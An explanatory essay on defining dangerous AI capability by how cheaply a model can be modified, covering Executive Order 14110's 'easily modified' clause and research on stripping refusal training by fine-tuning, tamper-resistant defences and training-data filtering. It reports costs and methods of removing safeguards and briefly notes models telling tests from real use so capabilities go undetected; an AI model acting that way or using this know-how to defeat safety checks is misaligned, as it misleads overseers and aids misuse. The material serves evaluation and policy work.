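# Defining Dangerous AI Capability by How Easily a Model Can Be Modified

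## What a model does when tested and what it can be made to do

In AI safety and regulation, a dangerous capability is an ability that would let an AI model do serious harm or help a person do it, for example by guiding a novice in making a biological weapon or by breaking into computer networks. Laboratories and governments look for such abilities by testing models, usually before release. But a test covers only the version of the model that was tested. People who later get hold of the model can train it further, connect it to better tools or remove the safeguards that made it refuse requests, and some of these changes cost very little. So anyone who writes a rule about dangerous models has to decide whether to apply it only to the model as released or also to what other people could turn it into.

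A model's *observed behaviour* is what it does in testing as released, with its safeguards in place. Its *latent capability* is what it can do after changes that cost no more than a stated amount. The definition includes a cost limit because it would otherwise cover almost every model.

### How developers build a model and restrain it

The models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of different strengths. Each strength is a number called a *weight*, and large models have billions of them. For practical purposes the weights are the model, so someone with a copy of the weights and suitable computers can run the model and change it.

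Training automatically adjusts a network's weights so that it makes fewer mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than a hundred experts, divides training into stages. In pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model with very broad knowledge, which may include things its developer would rather have left out. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

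Post-training then shapes the base model for use, with less computation than pre-training. Much of it is *fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model further on a small, chosen set of data. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from worked examples. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers, and the training process rewards answers like the ones they preferred. Developers use the same methods for refusal training, which teaches the model to decline certain requests, such as requests for help with a nerve agent. Refusal training changes the model's answers without requiring the network to lose what it learned about chemistry in pre-training, so the weights that carry that knowledge may stay much as they were.

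People usually use a model as part of a larger system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines a model such as GPT-5 with a chat window, web access and other software. A *filter* is a separate program in such a system that checks what goes into the model or comes out, and blocks what looks harmful. *Scaffolding* is software that gives the model tools, memory, repeated attempts or a plan to follow, so that it can carry out a task with many steps. A *safeguard* is anything meant to stop misuse, including refusal training, filters and limits on who may have an account.

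How well a safeguard holds depends a good deal on where the model's weights are kept. Users reach a *hosted model* only through servers run by its developer or a cloud company. The filter runs on those servers, and the company can watch for abuse and close accounts. An ordinary user who wants a forbidden answer has to find a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting the model that gets past the safeguards without changing the weights. Anyone can download an *open-weight model*, run it on their own machines without a filter, and fine-tune it as they like, and the developer cannot recall it. The developer's staff, or a thief, could do anything to a hosted model's weights that a downloader can do to an open-weight model's.

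### Why a refusal says little about ability

As a harmless example, suppose an examiner asks three models the same hundred questions in French, requires answers in French, and scores all three at or near zero. The guarded model reads and writes French well, but its developer trained it to answer any French question with a note that it works only in English. The rusty model was pre-trained on a fair amount of French. It understands most of the questions, but answers in English or breaks off halfway. The blank model's developer removed French from its training data.

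The guarded model and the blank model score nearly the same. Yet a little fine-tuning on French conversation would probably make the guarded model fluent, while it would barely improve the blank model's French. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that "a latent capability may be indistinguishable from an absent one" if testers compare only what models demonstrate.

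The reasoning in the French example also applies to requests about pathogens. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If such a model refuses every request from a tester, this shows that the safeguards hold against that tester's methods, but it is no evidence that the model lacks the ability to help.

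A failed attempt is only slightly better evidence than a refusal that a model lacks a capability. The model may have needed a tool, more than one attempt, or a hint about the form of answer the examiner wanted. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between a model's score in a given test and its best score after serious effort to improve it, and a single test run can't show how large it is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. It also describes an "evaluation gap", in which systems do well in controlled tests but worse in real conditions, so a high score after a lot of effort doesn't prove a real-world danger either.

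### Three kinds of change

A *modification* is any change made to the model, its tools or its safeguards after release. Modifications can raise a dangerous score in three different ways, which the French models illustrate.

Removing a safeguard exposes an ability that was already there, as with the guarded model. This is a familiar worry for open-weight models. A footnote in the *Glossary* from NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, notes that people can remove "superficial safeguards" from open models, and researchers have since measured how little that can cost.

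Drawing out performance means taking an ability the model partly has and making it reliable. The rusty model needs practice staying in French, or scaffolding that lets it check its work and try again. The modifier doesn't have to remove a safeguard or teach the model much French.

Teaching a model something new means adding information it lacks. A model that knows no French needs a lot of French vocabulary and grammar, and whoever modifies it has to find that material.

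The distinction matters to a regulator mainly because it affects the resources someone needs to obtain an ability. Donoway and colleagues argue that people with limited resources may be able to bring out a latent ability with very little data and computing power, whereas an ability that someone must teach presents a higher and more predictable barrier. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) offers some experimental support. It reports on a model fine-tuned to learn the identifier codes of medical terms in the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard catalogue of the signs of disease. The pretrained model already had weak knowledge of some pairings, though it did not reliably produce them. This partial knowledge was the strongest predictor of fast learning. The model finished learning the terms it half knew by the tenth pass through the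 training data, but was still learning the others at the twentieth. These codes are learned by rote, so the result might not hold for a long laboratory procedure. It also shows that the boundary between latent and taught abilities is gradual, since fine-tuning worked on both groups and the unfamiliar terms only took longer.

Donoway and colleagues propose a way to put a number on the difference. Show the model its training examples one at a time. Before it learns from each one, record how poorly it predicted the right answer, measured in bits (minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to that answer). From each of these errors subtract the average error that the finished model still makes on fresh examples, and add up the results:

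$$\mathrm{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\ell(\theta_{i-1};x_i,y_i)-L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)\right]$$

Here $\ell$ is the error on example $i$, with question $x_i$ and answer $y_i$, for the model as it stood just before that example, and $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the finished model's average error. The sum is the "excess description length", roughly the amount of usable regularity that the model learned from the data. For example, a model might start by guessing on a thousand yes-or-no questions, with one bit of error on each, and end up perfect. If it gets everything right after one example, the sum is one bit, and the model presumably already had the skill, which the example only elicited. If the error shrinks evenly over all thousand examples, the sum is about 500 bits, and the model learned much of the skill from the data. The paper supports the idea with proofs and toy models, but the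 number depends on the training method as well as the model, so a regulator could not measure it from the model alone.

The name of the technique is also not enough to tell which kind of change took place. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026), a position paper, argues that a better score after supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning does not by itself show whether the model gained a new ability or only came to favour answers it could already produce. It rejects the rule that supervised fine-tuning brings out old abilities and reinforcement learning creates new ones. A single fine-tuning run can simultaneously remove a refusal, make an unreliable skill more consistent and add a few facts.

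A standard that covers modified models has to say which kinds of modification count. Counting only the removal of safeguards would hold developers responsible for abilities they built and then suppressed, but it would miss a model with a latent ability that needs more training to appear, perhaps only an afternoon's work. Counting training that teaches a model new abilities may be unfair to the developer, because much of the danger then comes from the modifier's data, and almost any capable model could have learned from it. But excluding such training would require proving in every disputed case that it taught the model something new rather than drawing out an ability the model already had. Neither test scores nor the name of the training method can show that.

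I think most regulators would find it more workable to count all three and to measure ease of modification by everything the modifier uses, including data. Teaching would then mostly fall outside the definition because it takes so many resources. The exception is distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of a stronger one and, if the stronger model is good enough, can gain new abilities with few resources. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model.

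### The definition in Executive Order 14110

In the US, the Biden administration addressed the problem in *Executive Order 14110* (2023), issued on 30 October 2023. The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" by five conditions. The model must be trained on broad data, generally use self-supervision (learning by predicting parts of its training data, without human labels), have at least tens of billions of parameters (in effect, weights), and be applicable across a wide range of contexts. It must also be one that "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit, high levels of performance" on tasks that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples: substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; powerful automated cyberattacks; and evading human control by deception.

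"Exhibits" refers to observed behaviour. "Could be easily modified to exhibit" reaches latent capability, with the adverb standing where a price should be.

Under a companion sentence, models met the definition "even if they are provided to end users with technical safeguards" that try to keep those users from the unsafe capabilities. That sentence does not contain the word "easily", so on a plain reading a developer could not take a model out of the category by showing that its refusal training or filters were very hard to defeat. *Tamper resistance*, the effort needed to undo a safeguard when one has the model's weights, did not affect whether the model was covered. "Easily" applied to the other changes, drawing out unsafe capabilities and teaching them to the model. A developer who removed dangerous material from the training data would therefore have been in a different position from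 one who trained refusals on top of it. The model might then have no unsafe capability for a safeguard to hide, and the question would be how easily someone could add one.

The Biden administration imposed reporting duties on companies developing models in this category, but it did not ban the models or require a licence. It used the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government collect information from industry for national defence, to have the Commerce Department require reports from companies that were developing such models or intended to. The reports had to cover training plans and the security around them, who held the weights and how they protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. In a separate section, the administration ordered a public consultation on open-weight models and named fine-tuning and the removal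 of safeguards as risks, so the drafters plainly had modification in mind.

The order defines terms such as "floating-point operation" but not "easily". It sets no limit on the money, time or skill that an easy modification may take, and it does not specify who would make the modification. The developer of a hosted model can alter its weights at will, but someone without access to them cannot, so the same model might be easy or impossible to modify depending on whom the drafters meant.

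In practice nobody had to find out, because until the Commerce Department set technical conditions, the order applied the reporting duty to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The Institute for Law & AI, in *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, describes the result as two definitions side by side, one based on subjective evaluation of a model's characteristics and the other on a criterion that a company can check. Developers can estimate computing power before training starts and count it with some confidence afterwards. Capability is much harder to measure, and generally can't be measured until the model exists. The institute also notes a drawback of using computing power, which is that it is only a proxy for capability, and capability is only a proxy for risk.

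A count of operations is an especially poor substitute for judging how easily a model can be modified. The clause in the order concerned how little further work would make a model dangerous, but the count measures only the computation already used to train it. The stopgap did not require a developer to report a model trained with half the threshold amount, even if a few hundred dollars' work would make it dangerous.

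The Commerce Department kept this arrangement when it proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024) that September. The proposal repeated the whole definition, including "could be easily modified", and defined "company" and "United States" but not "easily". A company would have had to report only if it planned or carried out a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or had a very large computing cluster. "Training" included fine-tuning, but a fine-tuning run would have had to pass the same threshold by itself, and a modification that takes little compute never would. By the department's estimate, between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and the one for models was higher than "all or virtually all models in use".

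The vagueness could cause more trouble outside the reporting rule, because the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used the same definition in its draft guidance on misuse. Schuett, Williams and colleagues, in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, warned NIST that developers might struggle to tell whether the guidance applied to them. They estimated that at least 180 publicly released models met the conditions on size and self-supervision, or about 120 without narrow ones such as models trained only on biological sequences. Whether the guidance covered these models then depended on the clause about performance. They thought few if any of the models posed serious risks, but expected that others might disagree and that some companies would be overcautious. They still wanted NIST to keep some ambiguity in the definition, because nobody yet knew which models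 were dangerous, and to list clear inclusions and exclusions. That is a fair defence of "high levels of performance", where the uncertainty was scientific. It is a weaker defence of "easily", because how much effort a rule should assume is a decision, and the government could have made it in 2023.

President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. It was one of 78 measures listed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which also told officials to review agency actions taken under them. NIST's online glossary still gave the order's definition of *dual-use foundation model* in May 2026. A newer order, number 14409 of June 2026, sets up a voluntary review of "covered frontier models" and a classified process for deciding which models qualify, based on their cyber capabilities. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced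 Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the new order does not define "covered frontier models", leaving that to agencies with a deadline of 1 August.

### The idea as a formula

What the 2023 clause was reaching for can be written in one line. The latent capability of a model $m$ at budget $B$ is

$$C(m,B)=\max_{a\in A,\;\mathrm{cost}(a)\le B} S(m_a)$$

and a standard covers the model if $C(m,B)\ge T$.

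$S$ is the score on a fixed test of a dangerous task. $A$ is the set of modifications that count under the standard, and $a$ is any one of them or a combination. The set also includes making no change, which uses no resources. $m_a$ is the model after modification $a$. $T$ is the threshold score at which the ability becomes legally relevant. $B$ is the *modification budget*, meaning the money, time, skill, data and equipment that the standard assumes the modifier has. Because these resources are hard to convert into one another, $B$ may have to be a list of limits, all of which a modification must meet.

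The order of 2023 had words for $S$ and $T$, if loose ones. It left $A$ nearly open, and for $B$ it had "easily".

The "max" means that a model is judged by the best available modification, not a typical one. Testers can't try every modification, so their best result is only a lower bound on the maximum. If a team reaches $T$ within the budget, the model is covered, but failing to reach it doesn't prove that the model isn't. Deciding how many failed attempts should satisfy a regulator is a problem of test design.

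$C$ can also rise while the weights stay the same. When someone finds a cheaper fine-tuning method, some modifications that used to cost more than $B$ no longer do, so the standard may cover a model two years after release that it didn't cover at first. This is a problem for open-weight models, because copies are widely distributed by then.

When the budget $B$ is 0, the modifier can do nothing, so latent capability is the same as observed behaviour and the guarded model passes as harmless. When $B$ is unlimited, the modifier could overwrite every weight, which amounts to training a new model, or could write scaffolding that sends each question to a stronger model and returns the answer. Almost any model would then reach almost any threshold, and the score would describe what unlimited money can buy. Even at a finite budget, once $B$ approaches the hundreds of millions of dollars that a leading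 system costs to build, the modifier hardly needs the original model. The original model may become unnecessary at a far lower budget, depending on the *baseline*, which is what a would-be attacker could already do with other available tools and models.

Between those extremes, the budget chosen determines which models are covered. The scores below for the three French models are invented, and the threshold is 70.

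| Modification budget | Guarded model | Rusty model | Blank model | Covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | none |
| $200 | 88 | 35 | 0 | guarded |
| $20,000 | 90 | 78 | 15 | guarded, rusty |
| $2 million | 93 | 91 | 84 | all three |

The test, the threshold and the released weights are the same in every row. A lawyer could argue that "easily" refers to the second row or, for a well-funded group, the third. Whether the rusty model is covered depends on which reading a court accepts.

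## Removing safety training from a model

The $200 cost of exposing the guarded French model in the table above is invented but realistic. Since 2023, researchers have repeatedly undone the refusal training of real models, at computing costs from under 20 cents to just under $500.

### What it has cost since 2023

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tried to remove the safety training from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune on its own servers, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, a small open-weight model from Meta. They fine-tuned each model on ten harmful requests with compliant answers, then gave it 330 other forbidden requests and had GPT-4 grade the replies. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the share of replies with the worst grade rose from 1.8% to 88.8%, for less than $0.20. For Llama, it rose from 0.3% to 50%, and to 80% with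 fifty examples. Fine-tuning on ordinary data also weakened the safety training unintentionally, though less. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, a popular set of general instructions, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave worst-grade replies to 31.8% of the requests, up from 5.5%.

In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) undid the safety training of a model ten times larger for under $200. That covered the training examples and the rental of a single graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs these models. The original model refused to answer 744 of 783 harmful questions. The altered model refused 5, and its scores on two tests of general ability did not fall.

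Prices then dropped. *Badllama 3* (2024) reports removing safety training from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 in 45 minutes for under $2.50. By its account, the job took hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022, tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. It adds that only one person has to do the work, because the result fits in a small file that anyone can add to their own copy of the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) counts thousands of public text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, which other people need only download.

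Removing safety training from a far stronger model cost more, but still very little. *An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5* (2026) covers an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that is about as capable as the hosted models GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. With under $500 of computing and about ten hours of work, one red-teamer cut the model's refusals from 100% to 5% while preserving its core abilities. At professional wages, the ten hours probably cost more than the computing, and a beginner might have needed much longer.

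All these studies mainly measured how often a model answers rather than refuses. A model that gives useless answers is not much of a danger, so a regulator would also want to know how good the answers are.

### The Safety Gap Toolkit

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, put the two together. They work at FAR.AI, a research organisation for AI safety, and their toolkit is free software that removes the safeguards from an open-weight model and tests it before and after. Its main measure is a product:

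$$E = a \times c, \qquad \text{safety gap} = E_{\text{stripped}} - E_{\text{released}}$$

Here $a$ is accuracy on a proxy test, $c$ is the rate at which the model complies with dangerous requests, and $E$ stands for "effective dangerous capabilities".

The proxy test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which has nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions are harmless but draw on knowledge close to what would be dangerous. For each question, the toolkit checks which of the four options the model rates as most probable, so it gets an answer even when the model would otherwise refuse. The dangerous requests are a separate list of open-ended questions, with 283 on biological weapons, 312 on chemical weapons and 516 on cyberattacks. Another AI model judges whether each reply complies. Ideally a single test would use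 realistic dangerous requests with expert answers, but the authors knew of no such test and thought that publishing one could be a security risk.

The following models and numbers are invented. For simplicity, removing the safeguards does not change a model's accuracy.

| Invented model | Accuracy | Compliance as released | Compliance when stripped | Score as released | Score when stripped | Safety gap |
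|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.020 | 0.450 | 0.430 |
| Large | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.016 | 0.720 | 0.704 |
| Pure guesser | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.010 | 0.225 | 0.215 |

As released, the large model looks slightly safer than the small one, but it scores much higher once its safety training is removed. Compliance rises from near zero to near one in both models, so most of the difference between their gaps comes from accuracy. A wide gap can therefore mean that the model knows a lot, and not necessarily that the developer did the refusal training badly.

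Real models followed this pattern. Dombrowski and colleagues tested five sizes of Llama 3, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and five of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They removed safeguards mainly by fine-tuning the models on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. The released models typically complied with under 5% of dangerous requests, and the modified ones with up to 95%. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy on the biology questions, but accuracy rose with size, from around 55% for the smallest Llama to about 85% for the largest. The gap in scores between released and modified models therefore widened as models grew. Nearly all the released Llama models scored below 0.05 whatever their size (one 70-billion-parameter version complied more often than the rest), so a regulator who tested only released models would have seen almost no difference between the smallest and one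 400 times larger.

On a hundred harmless trivia questions, models fine-tuned to remove their safety training typically gave answers 10 to 30 percentage points worse than the originals', though the loss was smaller in larger models. This damage did not show up in the multiple-choice scores. A removal method that needs no training left the quality of answers about the same.

The paper acknowledges that it studied only two families of models, both with ordinary safeguards that weren't designed to survive fine-tuning. It also warns that the product is only a proxy. If a model does worse on dangerous questions than on related harmless ones, the measure exaggerates the danger.

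The pure guesser in the table knows nothing, yet it has a gap of 0.215 because guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time. Real tests have a higher floor. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part of WMDP. The smallest Llama's 55% is not far above what someone who knows no biology could get, so its score after stripping probably reflects the test's design more than knowledge of weapons. The rise from 55% to 85% is better evidence. Before setting a legal threshold on this scale, a regulator would have to subtract what guessing and test-taking tricks can earn.

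### Defences that are supposed to survive fine-tuning

Developers could respond by making refusal training harder to undo. The best-known attempt, TAR, simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the model so that its safeguards survive them. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR and called it the first method to hold up under the paper's own rigorous red-teaming. Dozens of other defences have appeared in recent years.

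Other teams can rarely reproduce the results that inventors report for defences against hostile fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues observe that papers on these defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples, but that the best result in other teams' tests is around several hundred steps. (A step is one adjustment of the weights, usually after a small batch of examples.) Inventors have to choose which attacks to test, and a defence that resists those may fail against a slightly different one.

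In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built a common test to settle such disputes. They subjected 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters to nine kinds of tampering, ranging from fine-tuning on harmless data to interfering with a model's internal signals while it runs. Five of the models were versions of one Llama model with published defences. For each pairing of model and tampering method, they tried 40 settings and kept the worst outcome, reasonably assuming that a determined attacker would also try more than once. Another AI model scored the replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were.

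An attempt counted only if it left the model's general ability mostly intact, as measured by MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The score could fall by no more than a tenth of its starting value, so a model that began at 45% had to score at least 40.5% afterward. This limit matters because, without it, the settings that made the model Qwen3-8B look most harmful also cut its MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%, leaving a model that agreed to every request but could give little useful help.

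Even with the condition, all 21 models reached a harm score above 0.74. Larger models were not better protected. In a smaller trial with 64 training examples, Llama 3 reached 0.93 at 70 billion parameters and 0.83 at 8 billion.

The defences differed mainly in how much they reduced the model's general ability. The published Llama model with TAR had a worst harm score 0.12 lower than the undefended version. But even before tampering, it scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 0.45 without the defence. Some of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from incorrect answers. The published model with CRL, a defence that alters how a network represents harmful requests, kept its general ability, but its worst harm score was 0.87, compared with 0.88 without the defence.

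Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences to three models themselves. Four (Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD) left the average harm score within 0.04 of the undefended figure on two of the models. Two others, CTRL and T-Vaccine, badly damaged the Llama models, cutting their MMLU-Pro scores from around 0.4 to under 0.1. Tampering still brought the average harm score to at least 0.70. TAR lowered the average harm score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

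Some defences worked against a weaker attack. When the researchers limited fine-tuning to 64 steps and made only 2% of the training data harmful, a carefully tuned version of Booster cut the harm score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Full-strength fine-tuning raised the score to at least 0.82 for every version they tried. These defences may therefore be worth having against accidents, such as a customer whose data happens to include a few bad examples, but they have not stopped people who deliberately try to remove safety training.

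Hossain and colleagues tested mostly small models, and only defences meant to preserve refusals. Later results for such defences are worse. In May 2026, Kuo, Smith and Yadav reported in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that changes requiring fewer resources and no training defeated two defences built to resist further training. One of the two, TAR, held up better than the other. Kuo and colleagues blame the approach itself, which suppresses harmful answers without removing the knowledge behind them.

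### Never teaching the ability

The alternative to training a model to withhold dangerous knowledge is to keep that knowledge out from the start. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data from which they had filtered documents related to biological threats. The filter first flagged documents containing suspicious terms. In one version, a small AI classifier then reviewed some of the flagged documents so that harmless biology could stay in. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the pre-training documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

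The filtered models resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text related to biological threats. This was more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the defences added after training could withstand. Harmless fine-tuning didn't affect the filtered models either, though it quickly undid the other defences.

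That is the strongest published result of its kind for a model this size, but it is less of an obstacle than it sounds. The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two GPUs, which would cost roughly $100 to $140 at $3 to $4 an hour per GPU. Casper and colleagues, several of whom also worked on *Deep Ignorance*, concede that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They say it is unclear how much the need to find suitable training text would hinder an attacker. If filtering does hinder someone, it is probably because the text is hard to find or because they would need far more of it than this fine-tuning run used.

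An attacker can also restore the ability without fine-tuning by giving the model the missing text. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the summaries of biology papers and let the models read the relevant summary before answering. The filtered models did well because they could read the facts they had never learned. One of the defences added after training interfered with this kind of reading, and combining it with filtering helped against several attacks. Nothing the team tested withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. In practice, the attacker would have to know which text to supply, and somebody who can find the right paper might not need the model to read it.

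In the evidence that Casper and colleagues review, filtering training data works best when developers remove a whole field of science or engineering. It does little about general tendencies, such as a willingness to be abusive, or about very narrow topics. One attempt to filter the training data of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, was ineffective. Hacking is an especially awkward subject to filter because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge, and a developer may not want to sell a model without it.

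Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) raised a more basic challenge in October 2026 with *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, which retested the models from *Deep Ignorance*. A network's weights can be rewritten, with almost no computation, so that every output stays the same but later fine-tuning goes faster or slower. After 293 steps of fine-tuning, the original filtered model answered 58.5% of its training questions correctly, compared with 68.9% for the unfiltered model and 69.3% for the rewritten filtered model. The researchers could also rewrite the unfiltered model to learn more slowly than the filtered one, without removing any of its knowledge.

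They conclude that filtering may have little or no effect on tamper resistance, which seems too strong. On questions outside the training set, the rewritten model reached 54% and the unfiltered one 60%, so some of the original 15-point difference remained (though there were only three runs of each, and the results varied by several points). The retest also stopped at 293 steps, far short of the 10,000 in the original study. But the retest does undermine any certificate that a model "resists 10,000 steps", because that number depends partly on the form in which the developer published the weights, and an attacker can change that form at almost no cost.

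Developers might make dangerous knowledge harder to restore by combining filtering with active suppression. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models of up to about 1 billion parameters, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. They filtered out the most strongly medical documents, then used some of them at regular intervals during pre-training to make the model worse at predicting medical text. The largest model treated this way had to be trained on 2.09 million tokens of medical text to match an unfiltered one, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone and 0.15 million after an older method that suppresses knowledge once training is over. The advantage grew with model size, from three times as many tokens as filtering alone in the smallest model to twenty times as many in the largest. The method somewhat reduced performance in biology, the subject closest to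 medicine, and affected other subjects much less.

Even a twentyfold increase can leave a small total. Fine-tuning on 2.09 million tokens would take about seven minutes at the speed in *Deep Ignorance*, which used a model nearly seven times larger. If the trend continues in bigger models, the method could become a serious barrier, but nobody has yet shown this at the sizes that worry regulators.

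A filtered model caught up after 100,000 tokens in one study and resisted for 300 million in the other, but the two studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi counted the tokens needed for the model to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size, while O'Brien and colleagues tested it with questions about biological threats. A model may learn the vocabulary and style of a field long before it can answer an expert's questions. Any rule that uses a figure for resistance therefore needs to name the test and the target score.

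### What this means for "easily"

Removing refusal training from an open-weight model is easy in any ordinary sense of the word. An individual can afford it, one expert did it to a near-leading model in about ten hours, and for many models someone has already put the result online. A court would not need a precise budget to reach that conclusion. The drafters of Executive Order 14110 did not let developers avoid the definition by adding safeguards, however strong. In hindsight, this hardly disadvantaged developers of open-weight models, because no refusal-based safeguard has withstood serious outside testing.

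"Easily" is much harder to apply to a model that never learned the dangerous material. If it refers to money, $140 is easy, and a filtered model is barely better protected than an ordinary one. If it refers to data and skill, whether the change is easy depends on whether the modifier can find and recognise the right text, which these experiments mostly assumed. For such models, the budget's limit on data therefore matters more than its limit on money, and the rule should specify whether the modifier may give the model documents to read.

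The effort needed to remove safety training also changes over time. A rule written in 2022 that treated anything over ten GPU-hours as difficult would have let through models whose safety training anyone could remove within minutes two years later. Regulators should probably keep the threshold fixed and update the list of known methods. They should also count the easiest way to get a model without safety training, including downloading one that somebody else has already modified.

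A regulator has little reason to give an open-weight model credit for refusal training or for filters that come with the download. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* notes that users can trivially disable such filters, though they still help against accidents and unsophisticated misuse. The paper also reports that people need only minutes and dozens of examples to undo training meant to resist tampering. A developer who claims a stronger defence should have to show that an outside team failed to break it within the stated budget, and that the model is still useful.

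Data filtering deserves some credit, but only for the subject the developer filtered and only up to the budget tested. The test should include fine-tuning, supplied documents, and both together. Regulators should repeat it when a result like that of Rosati and colleagues appears.

An assessment can give a hosted model credit for its refusal training and filters for as long as the developer keeps the weights secure and effectively controls any fine-tuning it sells. OpenAI's screening failed in 2023, when it flagged none of the 100 harmful examples that Qi and colleagues submitted for training. When the researchers mixed in an equal number of safe examples, which a company could do automatically to every customer's data, the share of replies given the worst harmfulness rating fell from 91.8% to 23.0%, still more than ten times the original model's rate.

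The UK institute's researchers rate careful choice of training data, and audits in which the auditor has full access and can modify the model, among the most important measures for open-weight models. Such audits are rare. When Casper and colleagues published their review in March 2026, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported testing it against hostile fine-tuning before release. For the other models, a regulator deciding whether to credit a safeguard would have had no such test from the developer to rely on.

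## Raising a model's performance after training

A model that refuses nothing may still be able to do much better than its first test score suggests. The rusty French model in the earlier example understood most of the questions but answered them badly, and real models often have the same problem with long or difficult tasks. People can improve their performance in several cheap ways, most of which don't change the weights.

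### How the same model gets a higher score

The simplest way to improve a trained model's performance is to change the prompt. A user can include a few solved examples or ask the model to work step by step. Writing out the steps helps because a model produces text one piece at a time and can use what it has already written, as a person does when working through long division on paper.

Another way to raise performance is to let the model attempt a problem several times. If it solves the problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is $1-(1-p)^k$. A model that succeeds one time in ten therefore has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. In practice the attempts are rarely independent, and someone has to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. This is easy when a program has to pass a test, but much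 harder when the only way to check a laboratory procedure is to carry it out.

Tools make up for things a model does badly. A calculator handles arithmetic, a search engine finds facts the model never learned, and a terminal lets it run its own code and read the error messages. Scaffolding organises the work, for instance by keeping notes or splitting a job among several copies of the model. Fine-tuning makes the model more reliable at a particular kind of task, or better at using a tool.

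All of these change the score, so a test result depends on both the model and the method of testing. "The model scored 30%" is short for something like "the model scored 30% with this prompt, one attempt, no tools and a limit of 100,000 tokens". Another team using a different method might get 60% from the same weights.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Ten extra points on a mathematics test and ten on a quiz may represent very different amounts of progress, which makes these techniques hard to compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the *compute-equivalent gain*. It is the factor by which a developer would have had to increase the computing used in training to get the same improvement. To find it, take a model trained with an amount of computing $C$, apply the technique and record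 the new score. Then estimate $C'$, the computing that would be needed to train a similar model to that score without the technique:

$$\mathrm{CEG}=\frac{C'}{C}$$

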